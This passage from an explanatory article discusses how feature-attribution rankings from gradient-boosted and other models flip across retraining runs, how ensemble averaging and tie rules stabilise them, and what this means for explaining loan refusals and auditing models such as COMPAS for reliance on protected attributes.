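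$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

On simulated data, the paper reports a flip rate below 1% within correlated groups when averaging over 25 models. In another of its simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

Averaging alone cannot lower the flip rate for two features that are exactly interchangeable. Swapping their names leaves the distribution of the averages unchanged, so both orders remain equally likely no matter how many models are trained. Reporting the features as tied makes the ranking stable, but this requires a rule for when to report a tie. The paper divides the difference between the averages by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. This rule still separates interchangeable features about 5% of the time, and with enough models it will separate any two features that differ at all.

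Real data can require far more than 25 models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% with 25 and to zero with 50. But the researchers had trained only 50 models, so the zero comes from a single ensemble, with no second one to compare it against. By their formula, independent ensembles of 50 would get the order wrong about one time in seven, and this pair needs about 120 models.

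In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), the full DASH procedure also varies the training settings and selects models that use different features. On simulated data with a feature correlation of 0.9, rankings from repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.977 with this procedure and 0.958 with the usual single model. Retraining with new random seeds and averaging also gave 0.977. A single model with about 15,000 trees had the lowest figure, 0.938, so adding trees to one model did not improve stability the way training separate models did.

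Laberge and colleagues had earlier proposed keeping only the comparisons on which all good models agree and leaving other pairs unordered. In their example, two features play identical roles, but averaging over five neural networks gives them attributions of 4.65 and 3.90. One network, the second most accurate of the five, ranked them in the opposite order. Requiring agreement avoids this spurious order. The resulting order depends on how much error a "good" model may have, and the method covers only certain classes of model, including linear models and random forests.

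### What the average no longer explains

An average over retrained models describes how such models tend to behave, but the deployed model may behave differently. If the bank deploys the model that returns $x_1$, correcting an error in the payroll record cannot change an applicant's result, even though the average gives that record half the credit. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that when a model uses only one of two correlated features, an attribution that credits only that feature is legitimate.

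The conflict between faithfulness and stability matters when a lender has to give reasons for a refusal. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason varied across 25 models for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants. Averaging across the models makes the reason stable, but the decision to refuse came from only one model, and that model's main reason may differ from the average one.

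SHAP attributions are additive over models, so the attributions for an average of models equal the average of the models' attributions. A bank that deployed the averaged model could therefore use the averaged attributions as an exact explanation of its decisions. This equality holds only for signed attributions, and the paper that presents the theorem averages absolute values.

### Auditing for reliance on a protected attribute

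Suppose postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, correlates with income, and predicts repayment about as well as income does. One training run may produce a model in which postcode ranks third and income eighth, and another may reverse them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads conclude that an audit based on a single model's ranking is no more reliable than a coin flip.

That is true of an audit meant to assess the training procedure. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model will get the same attributions if they compute them exactly. If that model relies heavily on postcode, it does not matter to people who were refused loans that another training run might have relied on income. The greater danger is that a lender could train many equally accurate models and submit the one in which postcode ranks lowest. An auditor who can retrain the model could check whether the submitted version is unusual.

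When auditors cannot inspect the deployed model, they can report the range of a feature's importance across all models in a class that fit well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) does this for COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Shuffling race and sex together multiplies a well-fitting model's error by between 1.00 and 1.56, depending on the model. The lower limit means that some good models of the score use neither feature, so the data do not prove that COMPAS relies on them. The upper limit is the most that any well-fitting model in the class relies on them.

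*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes a similar objection to the news organisation ProPublica, which had inferred racial bias from one linear model of the COMPAS score. In the paper's analysis of 7,214 defendants, some good models do not use race, and race tends to matter only in models where criminal history does not. But these models predict reoffending, not the COMPAS score, so they are weaker evidence about COMPAS.

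A low attribution for a protected attribute does not show that a model treats groups equally. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a neural network trained on census data in which race has a SHAP importance of 0.010, yet one racial group receives favourable predictions at 0.564 times the rate of another. The paper explains this disparity by features correlated with race. Comparing predictions between groups reveals the disparity without attributions, and changing only the recorded race tests whether the model uses it directly.
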